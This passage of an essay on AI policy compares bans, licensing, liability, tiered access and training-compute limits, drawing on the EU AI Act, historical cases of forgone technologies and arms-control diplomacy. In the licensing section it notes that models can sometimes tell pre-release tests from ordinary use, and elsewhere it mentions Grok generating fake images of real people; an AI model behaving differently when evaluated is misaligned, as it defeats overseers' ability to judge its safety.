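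So the EU bans the "nudification" app and regulates the general image model. The recitals list precautions such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and watching for abuse. AI companies use much the same methods against bioweapons and hacking. A similar law could ban tools sold for breaking into computers and require safeguards in coding assistants. The EU considers precautions adequate if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of abuse. That standard is sensible for a harm that happens one victim at a time, but it may be too weak where a single failure could start a pandemic.

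Enforcement began slowly. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the European Commission started by asking Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. The rule may be easier to enforce on general products than on those whose only purpose is abuse, because a company with a large lawful business in Europe has to take a possible fine of 7 percent of its worldwide turnover seriously, while an anonymous website may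 not.

The timing of the EU's rules also follows commercial use. Bans on uses with few respectable customers came first. The same regulation that added the ban on intimate images postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many ordinary commercial products, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The official reason is that technical standards were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is plausible, because a company needs a detailed standard to prove that a system is safe enough, but much less detail to know that it may not sell a nudification app. Regulation is meant to be cheaper than a ban, but this need for detail means it can take years longer to have any effect.

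### Rules that leave the product on sale

A licence requires the seller to prove that a product meets a standard before releasing it. This suits hazards that tests can detect and producers that regulators can find, such as the few factories that make botulinum toxin. Amodei's proposal to test every large AI model before release is effectively a licensing scheme. Its weakness is that the tests can be unreliable, since models can sometimes distinguish them from ordinary use.

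Licensing can also gradually become a ban. The research group AI Impacts studied several technologies that people developed slowly or not at all. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, it observes that regulators are blamed when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Nobody holds them responsible for good products they reject. According to the group, safety oversight made nuclear power stations in the United States ten times as expensive to build. A licensing body for AI would have the same incentives, which would please people who want a ban and alarm those who only want better safeguards.

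Liability leaves the regulator less to do, because the developer decides how to prevent harm and pays if it fails. The developer can also use knowledge that officials lack. Compulsory insurance could cover larger claims than the company in the example above could pay, but not the cost of a pandemic. Victims must also show who hurt them, which is hard when a criminal used an anonymous copy of a model. Liability therefore fits moderate, traceable accidents, such as an agent breaking into a supplier's computers.

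Tiered access gives different customers the same product under different restrictions. When the seller hosts the model, this is the least disruptive of these options, because most customers notice nothing. It does nothing about models with public weights, or about a company's own agents.

Limits on training computation are blunter. They restrict a model's scale because nobody can single out the dangerous capability inside it. A simple limit would stop a very large weather model as readily as one that could take over a company's network. But it also gives inspectors something to look for. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, considers computing power the most promising input to monitor for signs that a model is meant for military use. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a large training run needs enough chips, electricity and networking to leave evidence before the model is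 finished.

Computation is only a proxy for ability, and the relation between them changes. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of skill every year, then after three years a company could stay within the limit and build a model that would once have needed eight times as much computation. Some models also become more capable when they run longer on a question, without any new training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty from MIRI, therefore also restricts research, including work that would make AI more capable with the same computation and new ways of making chips that inspectors could not track. These restrictions make the limit more durable but considerably more burdensome, since they reach into universities and ordinary efforts to make software run with less computation.

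A threshold can trigger obligations instead of a ban. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and gave its developer extra obligations. Daley examines a similar idea for the United States and China, in which each would declare its largest training runs and let the other monitor them. This would warn each country of what its rival was building without stopping either. An error in this kind of threshold leads to some unnecessary paperwork or a missed warning, while an error in a ban's threshold can outlaw a harmless product or permit a catastrophic one.

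In his CEPA article, James Lewis says he thinks people do not yet understand AI well enough to set any threshold that would last, and that blanket bans attract politicians because they avoid the hard work of specifying the risk. His criticism of thresholds is fair for a permanent limit but applies less to one that officials review every year, though companies would find a changing limit harder to plan around.

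### Technologies that people gave up

One objection to this arithmetic is that societies often give up valuable technologies. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and many kinds of medical research among those slowed for safety or ethical reasons. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Even without a treaty to make them, countries have mostly avoided genetically modifying people. Grace also doubts that profit drives invention as strongly as people suppose. Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

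In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts tried to quantify such restraint. Its three detailed cases are geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, here to limit global warming), nuclear power, and challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups to early experiments |
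| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and thousands of lives a year | Local protest that became national, and accidents |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and at least 100,000 lives | Ethics boards with more reason to avoid harm than to seek benefits |

These estimates are very rough. The group's summary puts the annual cost of forgoing nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars in some cases. More importantly, a technology can benefit society without making money for the company that develops it. Everyone would share the benefits of a cooler climate, and no firm could charge for them. AI Impacts says this uncertainty about who could capture the value is its biggest reason for doubting that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. On this view, geoengineering has more in common with tuberculosis research than with a coding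 assistant that millions of people pay for.

Nuclear power is a closer match for AI, because electricity has paying customers. Italy banned it anyway, and Germany decided to close its plants. But both countries could replace nuclear power by burning gas and coal or buying electricity from their neighbours, so their citizens still had electricity. Whether people would accept a ban on better AI may depend on whether they see older or narrower systems as an adequate substitute.

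The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many more examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. He suspects that such cases are more common than people think, because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace in history. He also notes that restraint was easier because many of the abandoned projects faced long, uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, and a single institution often controlled the work. AI, by contrast, earns money at each step and has several competing developers.

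Grace would reply that the final step may not be profitable even though the earlier ones were. If a superintelligence would probably destroy everyone, including its makers, it has negative value, so nobody has to resist a temptation to build it. *Efficacy of AI Activism* similarly argues that general-purpose technologies are a poor comparison for restraining AI. This is plausible because a country could give up a particular kind of system without giving up AI, much as it can use electricity without nuclear power. But the danger will deter developers only if they believe in it and can tell when they are close to it.

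Norms can also restrain a field, and they can work quickly while it is small. For decades, climate scientists considered geoengineering research disreputable. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts. The mirror-life researchers rely on a similar norm. AI Impacts doubts that one could work as well in AI, where many people have already built careers, and adds that partial success may not be enough. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the risk from them, but a single sufficiently dangerous AI system might endanger everyone.

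### Paying to make a hazard separable

Deliberate work can also make a danger easier to separate from a product. Refrigerators once depended on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. Chemical companies developed replacements, which let governments phase out CFCs without ending refrigerator sales. Data exclusion and removable weights are early attempts to separate dangerous biological capabilities from the rest of an AI model.

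In the invented example, the safeguard left $200 million a year of expected harm, so research that halved this harm would be worth up to about $100 million a year to society. The company would spend almost nothing on that research because it expects to pay for only a small part of any disaster. Public money or a legal requirement could make up the shortfall. The EU's rule on intimate images does a little of this by comparing each company's precautions with the state of the art, so a better method developed by one firm can become the minimum for the rest. However, the rule also gives firms a reason to hide a promising but expensive method.

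But investment can't separate every dangerous capability from profitable products. Damage to the ozone layer was a side effect of a refrigerant, whereas coding and hacking draw on much the same skill. Investing in separation therefore looks more promising for detailed facts about viruses than for hacking. Against hacking, investment could still fund better customer checks or faster repair of the flaws that models find.

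Companies can also use the promise of future separation as an excuse, because they can always say that a safeguard is nearly ready and that a ban would be premature. If a rule allows a product only while specified safeguards pass an outside test, the company bears the burden of any delay, and it has the money and engineers to shorten it.

### Lobbying and foreign rivals

Companies that profit from a hazard can spend part of their income persuading officials that the risk is small or the rule unworkable, while the people at risk are scattered and mostly unaware of it. This suggests that governments will tend to ban unprofitable hazards, whether or not they are the most dangerous. American virologists lost their grants within weeks of an executive order, while no company that sells hacking-capable models has faced anything comparable for longer than nineteen days.

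But industry doesn't always want less regulation. DNA sellers, for example, support mandatory screening. Public anger can also outweigh lobbying. The EU added its ban on intimate images after the chatbot Grok briefly produced fake pictures of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. AI Impacts thinks such incidents shape rules for decades in ways nobody can predict. After Chernobyl, much of the public demanded an end to nuclear reactors rather than better ones. A government that drafts a narrow rule before an accident is less likely to end up with a broad one afterwards.

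Rivals abroad are the harder problem, because a ban in one country may only move the work to another. How much this matters depends on what the ban costs. In the first example, a ban on the $50 million activity prevented $1 billion of expected harm, so it would still break even if foreign rivals undid 95 percent of its effect. A ban on a $100 billion product already cost more than the harm it prevented at that level of risk, and each foreign competitor makes the balance worse. Grace complains that people dismiss a rule as worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. The arithmetic supports her for cheap bans, but an expensive ban may be worth having only if other countries cooperate.

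Regulation handles this better than a ban on development does. The EU's rules apply to anyone who sells there, so an American or Chinese company has to follow them or lose European customers. This leverage comes from the product's value. Closing a large market is expensive, but the threat of losing access to it gives companies a reason to comply. That threat doesn't work on a foreign army, or on a company that trains a dangerous model and never sells it.

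Lewis thinks that China and Russia are unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously. He recalls that China, in talks on conventional arms, carefully proposed thresholds that would cover American weapons and leave out its own. The leading country is also tempted to propose terms that favor itself. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled nuclear materials everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, since until then only the Americans would have had the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a warning that rivals will see an AI agreement as unfair if it locks in one nation's advantage. An immediate limit on computation would do roughly that for whoever has the best models now, unless the agreement shared some of the benefits. Wasil and colleagues point out that the nuclear and chemical agencies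 attract members partly by helping them with peaceful uses.

Better monitoring may not help rivals agree either. In 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley expects AI to make such disputes worse, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also infer a laboratory's methods and a country's military computing capacity from the same records. Each side would share less for fear of spying, which would lead the other to demand more.

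He thinks reciprocal warning is still possible while both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If one believed that the next model would permanently decide the competition, it would have little reason to let inspectors in.
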